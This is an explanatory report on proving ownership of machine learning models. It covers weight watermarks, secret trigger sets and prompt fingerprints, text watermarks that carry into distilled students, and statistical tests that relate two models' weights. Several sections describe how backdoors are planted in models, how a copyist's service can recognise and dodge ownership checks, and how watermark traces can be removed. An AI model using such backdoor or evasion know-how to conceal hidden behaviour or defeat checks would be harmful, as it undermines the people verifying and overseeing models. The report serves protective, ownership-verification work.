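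The marks had almost no effect on quality. Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, averaged 65.56 on ten standard tests without a mark and 65.59 with a typical customer mark. Guo and colleagues also add noise to the unmarked parts of the table, so that customers who compare their copies can't easily see where the marks are. In one configuration, the researchers could identify up to eight customers who had averaged their copies of Llama3-8B, but fewer in other configurations.

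Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, also embed the mark through training. Uchida's method reads the bits from the weights, while theirs reads them from the values that the model computes internally when it processes a secret set of texts. They look for patterns in those values that matter to the model's work but change little when someone compresses the model. They choose patterns of intermediate importance, because using the most important ones would harm the model too much and the least important would be easy to remove. An added loss term then pushes the model's values for the secret texts to the positive or negative side, depending on the owner's bits.

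They recovered every bit from five models with seven or eight billion weights, but the effect on quality varied. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 0.37 to 0.89 on four of the models. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, it rose from 59.52 to 77.31, and the score on a common-sense test fell from 67.4 to 60.4. An owner would therefore need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

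The payload also seems to have been only eight bits, since the reported accuracies move in steps of 12.5 percentage points. An unrelated model would match all eight bits once in 256 tries, so a perfect match alone would be weak evidence. Ding and colleagues therefore base the ownership decision on an overall score that accounts for how strongly the model's values lean towards the owner's bits.

Both methods still require white-box access. *SEAL* (2025) also ties its mark to a language model's internal representations, but adds a second check that uses only the model's answers. In its tests, both checks perfectly separated copies from independent models.

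## Embedding a mark in the model's responses

If the vine-leaf company can't get the app's weights, it has to look for its mark in the app's answers to a trigger set of secret pictures. A copy of the classifier's file will answer these pictures as the original does, but a copy made by extraction usually won't, because the copyist is unlikely to include them in its queries.

### Training on secret pictures

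Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, developed the version of this method that MPAI later assessed. The weakness in the title is that large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise odd exceptions without getting worse at their real task. An attacker can use this capacity to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to particular inputs. Adi and colleagues used it to plant an ownership mark:

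1. Collect 100 abstract images that have nothing to do with the network's task.
2. Give each image a label picked at random from the network's ordinary classes. One abstract image, for example, got the label "automobile".
3. Train the network on its ordinary data, adding two of the secret images to every batch.
4. To check a suspect model, send it the images and count how many answers match the chosen labels.

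The marked networks matched all 100 labels. Unmarked networks did about as well as guessing, matching 7 on a ten-class task and 1 on a hundred-class task. The mark hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which was 93.42% without it and 93.81% with it on the ten-class task. Adding the mark to an already trained network gave similar accuracy but made the mark easier to remove.

The owner still cannot reuse images revealed in a demonstration. But because the images and labels are random, nobody can work out the rest from those revealed.

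### Which pictures make good triggers

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger: unrelated pictures, ordinary pictures with added content, and ordinary pictures with added noise.

ETSI expects unrelated pictures, such as teapots, to do little harm to the model's accuracy, but considers the pictures easy to spot and the mark easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues gave all their unrelated pictures the same label, so a test could reveal only whether the mark was present. The random labels that Adi and colleagues used can carry a payload, because the owner can choose a different series for each customer.

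For a content trigger, the company could put a small logo on photographs of healthy leaves and train the classifier to label them all "downy mildew". A noise trigger uses a pattern of noise instead of the logo. ETSI notes that both kinds show only that a mark is present, since every trigger has the same label, but gives no other arguments specifically for or against them. Their main advantage seems to be that the queries look more like real ones. But the classifier has to learn different answers for nearly identical photographs, which is more likely to interfere with its real task.

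Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, made the added mark almost invisible. According to ETSI, the network trains on pictures with and without the mark so that it learns to tell them apart. In a related method, the owner's signature determines the labels, which links the triggers to the owner and lets the mark carry a payload.

The company could even use unaltered leaf photographs with wrong labels. The classifier would have to memorise these exceptions, and pruning or retraining could easily erase them. ETSI describes a training procedure that counters this by greatly strengthening the weights that matter most to the classifier's predictions.

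### How many matches count as proof

MPAI counts the mark as present if a model gives the chosen label to more than 40% of the triggers. With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated classifier has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, so it should match about ten. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least 40 is

Σᵣ C(100, *r*) × 0.1^*r* × 0.9^(100−*r*), for *r* from 40 to 100

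This comes to about 3 in 10^15. Strictly, "more than 40%" means at least 41 matches, which lowers the probability to about 5 in 10^16. Even if the company searched a million unrelated apps, a false positive would be extremely unlikely.

The independence assumption is reasonable if the owner drew the labels at random. Even if an unrelated classifier calls every strange picture "black rot", it will match only about ten of the 100 labels, because about that many will be "black rot". The calculation doesn't work if all the triggers have the same label.

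As with keys for marks in the weights, the calculation also fails if the claimant chooses the labels after seeing the suspect model's answers, so the company should publish a commitment to its trigger set in advance.

The right threshold depends on the number of classes, so 40% doesn't suit every classifier. If the classifier only answers "healthy" or "diseased", an unrelated one has an even chance of matching each label and will reach 40 matches out of 100 about 98% of the time. The company would need about 80 matches to bring the probability of a chance result down to one in 1.8 billion. With a thousand classes, even ten matches out of 100 would be almost impossible by chance.

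The number of triggers also matters. With ten triggers and ten classes, a score above 40% requires only five matches, which an unrelated classifier would reach about once in 600 tries.

### What the mark costs

MPAI tested trigger sets on the same two classifiers it used for marks in the weights. The marked networks gave the chosen label to every trigger at all five values of ρ, a setting the specification doesn't explain.

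| ρ | VGG16: change in classification error | ResNet8: change in classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 5 | 12% | 15% |
| 10 | 7% | 7% |
| 50 | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 12% | 16% |

As in the earlier table, these are relative changes and could be increases or decreases. They look worse than the results Adi and colleagues reported, but the two may be fairly consistent. In the ten-class experiment, the error rate fell from 6.58% to 6.19%, a relative improvement of about 6%. The changes in the table also follow no clear pattern as ρ rises, which again suggests normal variation between training runs.

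At ρ = 10, which MPAI used for its other tests, the change was 7% for both networks. Uchida's method of marking the weights did better, with changes of 2% and 5% at its usual strength. Trigger sets also lengthened training more, by 62.69% on average. A three-day run would take almost two extra days, compared with about 12 hours for Uchida's method.

MPAI's specification also covers networks that segment, enlarge or generate images, but it reports trigger-set results only for classifiers. The method doesn't carry over directly to segmentation networks, which label every pixel, for example to outline the diseased part of a leaf. The owner can't simply assign one wrong label to a picture. Counting matching pixels would exaggerate the evidence, because neighbouring pixels usually have the same label and so are far from independent. *A Black-Box Watermarking Modulation for Semantic Segmentation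 Models* proposes a method for this task that links visual data to the meaning of text, and describes the area as largely unexplored.

### Secret prompts in language models

In a language model, the trigger is a secret prompt and the label is a fixed reply. Researchers usually call these watermarks "fingerprints".

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 11 widely used models, usually with ten secret prompts per model. Each prompt contained the word "FINGERPRINT" after a garbled string drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random items from the model's vocabulary. The correct reply to all ten was the Japanese word for "hedgehog".

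Xu and colleagues trained the model on only 60 examples, with five ordinary instructions for each secret one to keep it from producing nonsense. Training took less than a minute on one GPU for a model with 13 billion weights. They recommended updating all the weights if the owner expects to have only black-box access later, but found that this could harm performance on standard tests unless they trained the model carefully.

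Russinovich and Salem's Chain & Hash, also from 2024, uses a cryptographic technique to choose the replies. This makes it harder for an owner to pick prompts and replies that happen to fit someone else's model. The prompts can be sensible English questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method had been used with no more than 100 pairs of prompts and replies.

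An owner may need far more than 100 pairs, since it has to assume that each prompt becomes useless after one test. Nasery and colleagues found that the earlier designs forced a choice. Garbled prompts barely affect the model's normal work, but a service can easily filter them out. Natural prompts are much harder to filter, but when the replies were random, the model's test scores dropped significantly after about 256 pairs. Their solution was to choose replies that are unusual but still make sense:

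1. Use a language model to write a natural English text that starts with a common word.
2. List the words or word fragments that the owner's model might write next, from most to least probable.
3. Skip the most probable ones, which together account for 80% of the probability.
4. Pick one of the next three at random as the secret reply.
5. Train the model on these pairs together with some of its ordinary output, and keep pulling its weights back towards their original values to limit the damage.

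Nasery and colleagues embedded 24,576 pairs of prompts and responses in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. In one pair, the prompt ends with "From the majestic mountains to the serene oceans", and the marked model continues with "and everything in between".

The statistics are similar to those for pictures. The owner picks each reply at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model has at most about a one-in-three chance of matching it. For *M* prompts, *m* matches and *k* candidates, Nasery and colleagues show that

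false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) applied this formula to 1,024 prompts with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, which requires 401 matches. That rate would be too high for screening thousands of models, but requiring 445 matches would reduce it to less than one in a billion.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a marked model may not give the secret reply every time. Nasery and colleagues found that increasing this randomness made the marks harder to detect but also made the model perform worse.

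A large supply of pairs also helps identify which customer leaked a model. If each customer's copy had entirely different pairs, several customers could compare their copies' answers and suppress any that differed. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each pair at random to about a quarter of the copies. With 2,048 pairs in total, any three copies share about 29, on which their answers agree. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, slightly larger sets of pairs almost always identified at least one colluder.

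By 2026, the main concern had moved from how many secret prompts a model can hold to whether someone can detect or suppress them. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further designs. One builds its prompts from vocabulary items that were rare in the model's training data, which affects performance less. The other hides the ownership information inside a normal-looking reply. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* makes the mark depend on what a prompt is about. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (August 2026) looks for distinctive answers that the model already gives, instead of inserting a mark.

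### Is the mark a security risk?

ETSI acknowledges that most black-box watermarks are backdoors, though legitimate ones. This is awkward for customers, because security testing is meant to find such hidden behaviour. A tester who finds a trigger may not be able to tell whether the owner or an attacker put it there. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a self-driving car misread any speed-limit sign with a sticky note on it.

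The danger depends on the trigger. Someone who discovers that the leaf classifier calls a particular teapot "downy mildew" can't do much harm. The logo is more dangerous because it may work on any healthy leaf. A dishonest grower who learned about it could add it to photographs of healthy vines and claim insurance for mildew.

Unrelated pictures are therefore the safer choice for customers. The company could also tell customers that the classifier has an ownership mark and let an independent tester examine the trigger set in confidence. This would address the complaint that the mark is concealed, but a customer could still use backdoor-detection tools to remove it.

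Another approach is to design a mark that doesn't require the model to give wrong answers. *WGLE* (Li and Liu, 2025) does this for graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as bank accounts that send each other money. For each link, the method compares how much the two accounts' data differ with how much the network's predictions for them differ. The owner fine-tunes the network so that the gap between these two differences is positive on some secretly chosen links and negative on others. Each sign stores one bit of the payload, and the network still classifies the accounts correctly.

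The owner can read the whole payload with one query, even after selling many differently marked copies. In tests on six datasets and six network designs, the method always distinguished copies from independently trained models. Accuracy fell by 0.85% on average, compared with 0.57% for a backdoor-based mark. The method relies on links between items, so the vine-leaf company can't use it for separate photographs.

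### When a service recognises the check

A black-box check depends on answers from a service that the suspected thief controls. Hitaj and Mancini tested whether such a service could recognise the triggers. They trained detectors to separate ordinary photographs from likely triggers, and had the service give a random answer to any image that looked suspicious. Detectors built on five different image networks were right about 93% to 96% of the time, so Hitaj and Mancini estimated that fewer than one trigger in ten would go undetected.

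With 100 triggers and ten classes, about ten triggers might get through and match, and about nine of the other 90 would match by chance. These 19 matches are far below MPAI's threshold, but an unrelated classifier would match at least 19 only about once in 220 tries. That isn't enough for an accusation, though it would justify further investigation. If the same proportions held for 1,000 triggers, 190 matches would be very strong evidence, since the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in 10^15.

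Detection was easy because Hitaj and Mancini trained the detectors on abstract images like the ones they had to detect. The results are weaker evidence about triggers that resemble ordinary photographs. A detector that is wrong 4% to 7% of the time may also give random answers to some genuine users, which is a serious fault in an app that diagnoses diseases.

Hitaj and Mancini also tested a service that combines several stolen models and returns their most common answer. With seven digit classifiers, each marked with ten triggers, the owners could confirm at most about a quarter of their triggers on average. With three classifiers, they could confirm 34%.

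Hitaj and Mancini concluded that the owners could not prove theft. This conclusion is reasonable for sets of ten triggers, since an unrelated classifier would match three or more about 7% of the time. But 34 matches out of 100 would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries. Larger trigger sets, with a threshold calculated for the task, might therefore detect theft that a fixed 40% rule would miss.

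ETSI recommends triggers that a service can't distinguish from ordinary queries. Li and Zhang tried to achieve this with almost invisible marks on pictures. Nasery and colleagues used natural prompts for the same purpose, since a service that blocked everything resembling them would also block its real users. For the leaf classifier, however, hidden marks on real leaves bring back the risk of insurance fraud, so the company has to weigh its customers' safety against the chance that a thief's service will recognise the check.

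## Marking outputs and training data so that copies carry the mark

If the app's makers extracted a copy of the classifier through the company's service instead of obtaining its file, that copy has no mark in its weights and probably won't respond to the trigger set.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses a tiny network to show how a copy can lose the mark. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if their sum is greater than 1. As a secret mark, it also outputs 1 whenever the second number is −1. A copyist who sends only ordinary numbers gets a copy that handles those correctly but outputs 0 for the secret input. To survive extraction, the mark has to be present in the data the copyist collects.

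### Wrong answers that a copy learns

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the mark in the service's answers. The service deliberately gets a small share of them wrong, for which ETSI gives less than 0.5% as an example. Anyone who trains a network on the answers teaches it these mistakes, which then work as a trigger set. For each photograph, the service does the following:

1. It computes a keyed hash, which depends on both the photograph and a secret key. The result looks random but is the same every time.
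2. It uses the first half of the hash to decide whether to alter the answer. To alter 0.4% of answers, it picks the photographs whose values fall in the lowest 0.4% of the possible range.
3. If it alters the answer, it uses the second half to shuffle the probabilities of the likeliest diseases, so that black rot might swap places with downy mildew.
4. It saves the photograph and the wrong answer under the customer's account.

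Brightening a photograph slightly would normally change its hash, and if the answer changed too, that could reveal the mark. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing the network's coarse internal description of the photograph, although their main experiments did not do this.

Identifying a copy takes fewer wrong answers when the model has more classes. Szyller and colleagues assumed a million customers and counted a model as a copy if it repeated more than half of one customer's wrong answers. To keep the chance of any false match below one in 18 billion billion, they needed 109 wrong answers for ten classes and 27 for 256. Given how many queries extraction takes, they had to alter between 0.03% and 0.43% of answers.

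They then extracted six image classifiers. The copies repeated between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, so all six passed the test. However, a copyist with unlimited suitable data could remove the mark and keep the copy's accuracy.

Spreading the queries over many accounts also weakens the evidence. The distillers in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At a rate of 0.43%, each account would receive about three wrong answers, so the company would have to link about 38 accounts to collect 109 of them.

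The service can't tell copyists from honest customers, so it alters answers for both. If the cooperative sent 5,000 photographs during an outbreak, it would get about 21 deliberately false diagnoses, and some growers might spray the wrong fungicide. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict between usefulness and security as a critical problem for extraction defences in general. The conflict seems a good reason not to use this method for a diagnostic service.

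### Triggers that share the task's features

Jia and colleagues found that a network tends to recognise ordinary watermark triggers with different neurons from those it uses for its real task. Someone copying the model can therefore reproduce the task without the triggers. To prevent this, their entangled watermark makes the network use the same neurons for both.

The company could add a small symbol to photographs of black rot and label them "downy mildew". During training, it would push the network's internal values for these pictures towards those for real downy mildew. A copy trained on the model's answers to only ordinary photographs should learn some of the response to the symbol as it learns to recognise the disease.

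The training loss becomes

ordinary loss − *κ* × (entanglement, summed over the layers)

where *κ* sets the strength of the mark. To calculate entanglement, the company treats the marked pictures and the real downy mildew pictures as two groups. The closeness of two pictures is e^(−*d*²/*T*), where *d* is the distance between their internal values and *T* sets the scale. Then

entanglement = −average of log(closeness to own group / closeness to both groups)

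If the groups are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the entanglement is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the entanglement rises to about 0.69. The loss subtracts the entanglement, so training favours mixing.

In tests on six combinations of dataset and network, copies gave the chosen answer to 38% of entangled triggers on average, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. The rate for entangled triggers ranged from 66% for handwritten digits to 19% for a set of small colour photographs. Jia and colleagues gave the copyist the original training pictures and the network's architecture, which a real copyist might not have.

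They aimed for 95% confidence, which is too low for an accusation. The company could use more triggers, since it can put the symbol on as many photographs as it likes. But all the triggers have the same label, so the company would also need to measure how often unrelated classifiers output that label.

ETSI reports that entangled watermarks reduce accuracy by up to 20%. Jia and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.81 percentage points and a maximum of about 3. They also found that stronger marks tend to reduce accuracy more, so ETSI's figure may describe an extreme setting. The symbol raises the same concern about insurance fraud as the logo discussed earlier.

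### Marked photographs

The company can also mark its photographs before training, using the Facebook method mentioned at the start. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) explains how the method works. ETSI points out that the method proves ownership of the data, not of the model.

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. It has a list of weights *w* for each class, and it chooses the class whose weights best match the features. The company picks a secret random direction *u* for each disease and imperceptibly changes the pixels in photographs of that disease, so that their features move slightly in that direction. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat the shift as a sign of the disease, which tilts the disease's weights *w* towards *u*.

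The test measures the tilt as the cosine similarity, *u*·*w* / (|*u*||*w*|). Without marked data, this averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features. With 512 features, that is 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 for even one disease would be strong evidence. Another network has its own features, so the tester first uses unmarked pictures to work out how the two sets of features correspond.

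Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They report results as p-values, the probability that a model trained without marked data would score at least as high. Marking 1% of the photographs gave a p-value of about 0.0001. ETSI gives 2% as the share that leaves a significant mark. Both figures depend on training with randomly cropped photographs, which is standard practice. With central crops, marking 2% gave a weaker p-value of about 0.02, and clear detection required marking 5%.

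Even if a copyist queries the company's service with its own photographs, the mark can reach the copy through the service's answers. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second network on the probabilities given by a marked network. They detected the mark in the second network when at least 2% of the first network's training data was marked.

The owner can use the same process to test a suspect model without access to its weights, by extracting a copy and examining the copy. A direct black-box test, which checks whether the suspect does better on marked photographs than on unmarked ones, required marking 20% of the data. All these results assume that whoever trains the model isn't looking for marks, and Sablayrolles and colleagues expect that a careful analysis would reveal the marks.

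### A trace in a language model's words

Someone who copies a language model trains a student model on the text of its answers. The owner can mark those answers without making any of them wrong, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence.

One common method raises the probability of words, or more precisely tokens, on a secret list. A secret key and the preceding words determine a new random list for each word, which might contain a quarter of the vocabulary. For example, if a model gives "has" a 30% chance of following "The leaf", and "has" is the only likely word on the list, a typical setting raises its chance to about 90%.

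To test a text, the owner recreates the lists and counts the favoured words. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the usual score:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Here *T* is the number of words, *G* is the number of favoured ones and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each list. Suppose *γ* is 0.25, and the student picked up only a slight preference, using favoured words 27% of the time:

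| Text tested | Words | Favoured words | *z* | Chance without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked answer from the original model | 200 | 110 | 9.8 | Less than 1 in a billion billion |
| One answer from the student | 200 | 54 | 0.65 | About 28% |
| Many answers from the student | 10,000 | 2,700 | 4.6 | About 2 in a million |

A single answer from the student looks unmarked, but the preference becomes clear over thousands of words.

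Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, carried out the original study of this trace. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then used them to train an older model, Llama-1-7B. They varied the share of marked text from 0 to 100%. The amount needed for detection depended on what the owner had:

| Access to the student | Record of the answers used in training | Share of marked text | p-value |
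|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Written answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Word probabilities | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Written answers only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The last case is the most realistic for a distiller hiding behind many accounts. The test took about 10,000 queries, which a suspicious service might notice. The tester also has to ask about the right subjects. When a student had learned from marked English text, its answers in other languages carried a much weaker trace.

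The test can also wrongly flag a student that never trained on marked text. The owner prompts the student with marked text, and the student may repeat phrases from the prompt that contain favoured words. In one check, this repetition gave models that had not trained on marked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Sander and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring each combination of words only once and ignoring any that appeared in the prompt. A court should therefore ask how the owner handled repetition before accepting a very small p-value.

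### Labelling AI text is a different job

Developers also watermark text so that the public can tell whether AI wrote it. Google uses the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini, and Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Legal duties to label AI-generated content concern this use. Testing for such a watermark involves examining one piece of text, whereas a distillation test examines a model to determine what it learned from.

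A watermark that labels text well can still be poor at detecting distillation. Sander and colleagues tested one whose lists depended on the four preceding tokens. A marked passage of 100 tokens gave an average p-value of around 10⁻⁷. But after a student model had trained entirely on such text, 30,000 tokens of its output gave an average p-value of about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence. When the lists depended on one preceding token, the student's p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁴.

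The number of preceding tokens matters because the student has to learn each list from examples. "Leaf" appears often in the training data, but a particular sequence of four tokens is rare. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in a student trained on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. With three preceding tokens, they could not detect a favoured-word mark even in a million tokens of the student's output. SynthID-Text left no detectable trace with just two preceding tokens. Nobody tried to remove the marks in these tests. When Pan and colleagues did, two methods eliminated the trace in every setting, and one of them left the student about as capable as before.

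### Newer marks and tests

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents one watermark for both jobs. It uses a secret key to give every possible next word a number *R* between 0 and 1, rather than favouring a list of words. It picks the word with the highest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's ordinary probability. If "shows" has a probability of 0.4 and an *R* of 0.5, it scores 0.18. If "has" has a probability of 0.3 and an *R* of 0.9, it scores 0.70 and wins. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original probability. People who compared 6,000 pairs of texts in five languages noticed no difference in quality. The mark also passed to student models.

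Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the test. They don't count words. They compare the suspect's answers with text that the original model writes under the real key and under many decoy keys:

1. For each collection of text, they calculate how a small public model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely.
2. They remove the kinds of change that unmarked models' answers also produce, such as those due to the subject.
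3. They rank the keys by how closely the remaining change matches the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first against 999 decoys.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 student models trained on a DeepSeek model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark used the shortest context, compared with 29% for the earlier word-based test. With the longest context they tried, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. The test still worked after quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text weakened it. After that training, the trace remained in the weights, but only a white-box check could find it.

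This is a large improvement, but more than half the students still went undetected in the hardest setting. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is not a copy. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also too high for screening thousands of models. Reducing it to one in a million would take 999,999 decoys, and the original model would have to generate text under each one.

Other researchers mark the content of the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning so that student models trained on it inherit a recognisable mark. The method is meant to keep missed marks and false alarms rare without making either model less accurate.

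*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to hide a mark in the original model's scores, for cases where distillers collect only those scores and none of the model's own answers. The student picks up the mark in the form of its answers and its way of solving problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate removal weakened it more than that training did.

Even a clear trace shows only that a model learned from marked material, not how its developer got that material. Sander and colleagues note that training on another model's output can be accidental, for example when paid annotators secretly use a chatbot. An owner who alleges deliberate distillation therefore also needs account records like those in the 2026 cases.

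## Identifying a model that carries no inserted mark

Each mark described so far works only if the vine-leaf company inserts it before anyone takes the model. If the company sold the classifier unmarked, it can only compare the app with the classifier itself. The two will resemble each other to some extent, because both diagnose vine diseases and honest competitors often use the same public networks and photographs. The company therefore has to find a resemblance that copying would cause but a shared task, network or set of photographs would not.

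### Comparing the weights

If a court gives the company access to the app's weights, it can begin with four quick checks:

1. Compare the architectures: the number, type and size of the layers.
2. For language models, compare the tokenizers, which split text into the fragments that a model reads.
3. Compare simple statistics, such as how widely the weights in each layer vary.
4. Where layers have the same shape, compare their weights position by position.

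A matching architecture is weak evidence of copying, because developers publish their designs and others reuse them. The language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 have very similar architectures, but *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) found no significant relationship between their weights. A different architecture doesn't rule out copying either. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B from Llama 3.1-8B by keeping 16 of its 32 layers and narrowing them.

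Comparing weights position by position works if nobody has changed the file much. But it is easy to defeat, because reordering a layer's neurons, like reordering the filters discussed earlier, doesn't change the model's answers. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reordered three language models this way, and the similarity between each model and its reordered copy fell to zero.

Some measures don't depend on the order of a model's neurons. HuRef, an earlier method, multiplies certain weight matrices together. If a reordering shuffles the columns of matrix *A* and the rows of the next matrix *B* in the same way, the shuffles cancel out and the product *AB* doesn't change. Other methods use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and are also unaffected by reordering. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-intrinsic,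 Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* that singular values clearly separated related language models from unrelated ones, even after pruning and quantisation. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) takes a similar approach.

### Comparing how two models represent the same texts

REEF compares the values that two models compute internally when they read the same texts. It has four steps:

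1. Give both models the same texts. The main experiment used 200.
2. Record the values of all the neurons in one layer for each text.
3. For each model, make a table showing how similar its values are for every pair of texts. To fill in an entry, multiply the two texts' values neuron by neuron and add up the products.
4. Compare the two tables.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three texts give the values (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The table's entries are 2 for the first and second texts, 2 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. Swapping the neurons changes the values to (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0), but the entries are still 2, 2 and 0. The table's size depends only on the number of texts, so the method can also compare layers of different widths.

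If *K* is one model's table and *L* the other's, the score is

tr(*KHLH*) / √(tr(*KHKH*) × tr(*LHLH*))

Here *H* removes the row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The score is in effect a correlation between the two tables. Doubling all of a model's internal values multiplies its table by four, but the score stays the same because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor.

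Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.96 on average against their parent, while unrelated models scored 0.24. Llemma, a derived model that was trained further on about 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.996, whereas its HuRef score was only 0.23. The three scores reported for one group of merged models match those of three pruned models to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

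A high REEF score doesn't always mean that someone copied weights. FuseLLM started as Llama-2-7b and was trained on the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.67 and 0.62 against those two, although it contains none of their weights. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to identify every model that contributed. For the vine-leaf company, a moderately high score could arise because both models learned from the same teacher model.

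The score also isn't a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold. The gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on one collection of texts and 0.5 on another, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other. When Zhang and Goldstein compared Llama 3.1-8B with the unrelated Qwen3-8B, some pairs of layers scored above 0.9.

Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated language models. Their own method aligns the models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token. Another, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares how much the weights vary from layer to layer.

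| Method | Accuracy | Related models found when 1% of unrelated ones are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | 100% | 100% |

HuRef did better than REEF on this benchmark, but the REEF paper reported the opposite. Its tests deliberately included extreme changes that defeat HuRef, while the benchmark puts more weight on false positives, which matter a great deal in a search.

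*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares HuRef, REEF and its own method, which uses internal patterns linked to refusing harmful requests. It reports that each method identified the correct parent of all 48 derived models. But each method only picked the closest match among six model families. A model unrelated to all six would also have a closest match, so the test doesn't measure false positives.

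### Testing whether two models started from the same weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate a p-value instead of choosing a similarity threshold. The p-value's null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two models started training from independently drawn random weights.

Two models that learned from the same photographs still count as independent in this sense, and so does a student trained on another model's answers. A very small p-value therefore rules out shared data and shared teachers as explanations. However, a large p-value doesn't show that a rival model wasn't extracted, because an extracted copy normally has its own starting weights.

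The test relies on the arbitrary order of neurons. When training begins, no position in a layer is special, and ordinary training treats all positions alike. If the app's makers trained their own network, its 17th neuron has no more reason to resemble the classifier's 17th neuron than any other. If they fine-tuned the classifier, the neurons will mostly have stayed in place. The test works like this:

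1. Pair each neuron in a layer of one model with a neuron in the same layer of the other, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total similarity.
2. For each pair, calculate *d*, the difference between the two neurons' positions.
3. For a layer with *h* neurons, calculate the rank correlation

   *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

4. Convert *r* into a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

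With five neurons whose partners are in positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 0.9, but five neurons are too few to prove much. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the correlation between independent models has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an *r* of 0.3 would arise by chance less than once in 10^20 tries. Combining layers makes the test stronger. If each of 32 layers gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

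The p-value is valid as long as the company's own training treated all positions alike, as most common training methods do, so the company doesn't have to trust the app's makers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 language models with the same architecture. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including the pair Llemma and Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. Two other models of the same size gave p-values of 0.54 and 0.57, as expected for unrelated models.

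In a further check, two networks trained on the same data, but with different starting weights and data order, gave unremarkable p-values throughout. This is good evidence that shared data doesn't cause false matches. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a similar result for its own test, even when the networks saw the same data in the same order. It also found that earlier fingerprints largely measured how similar the subjects of the models' training data were.

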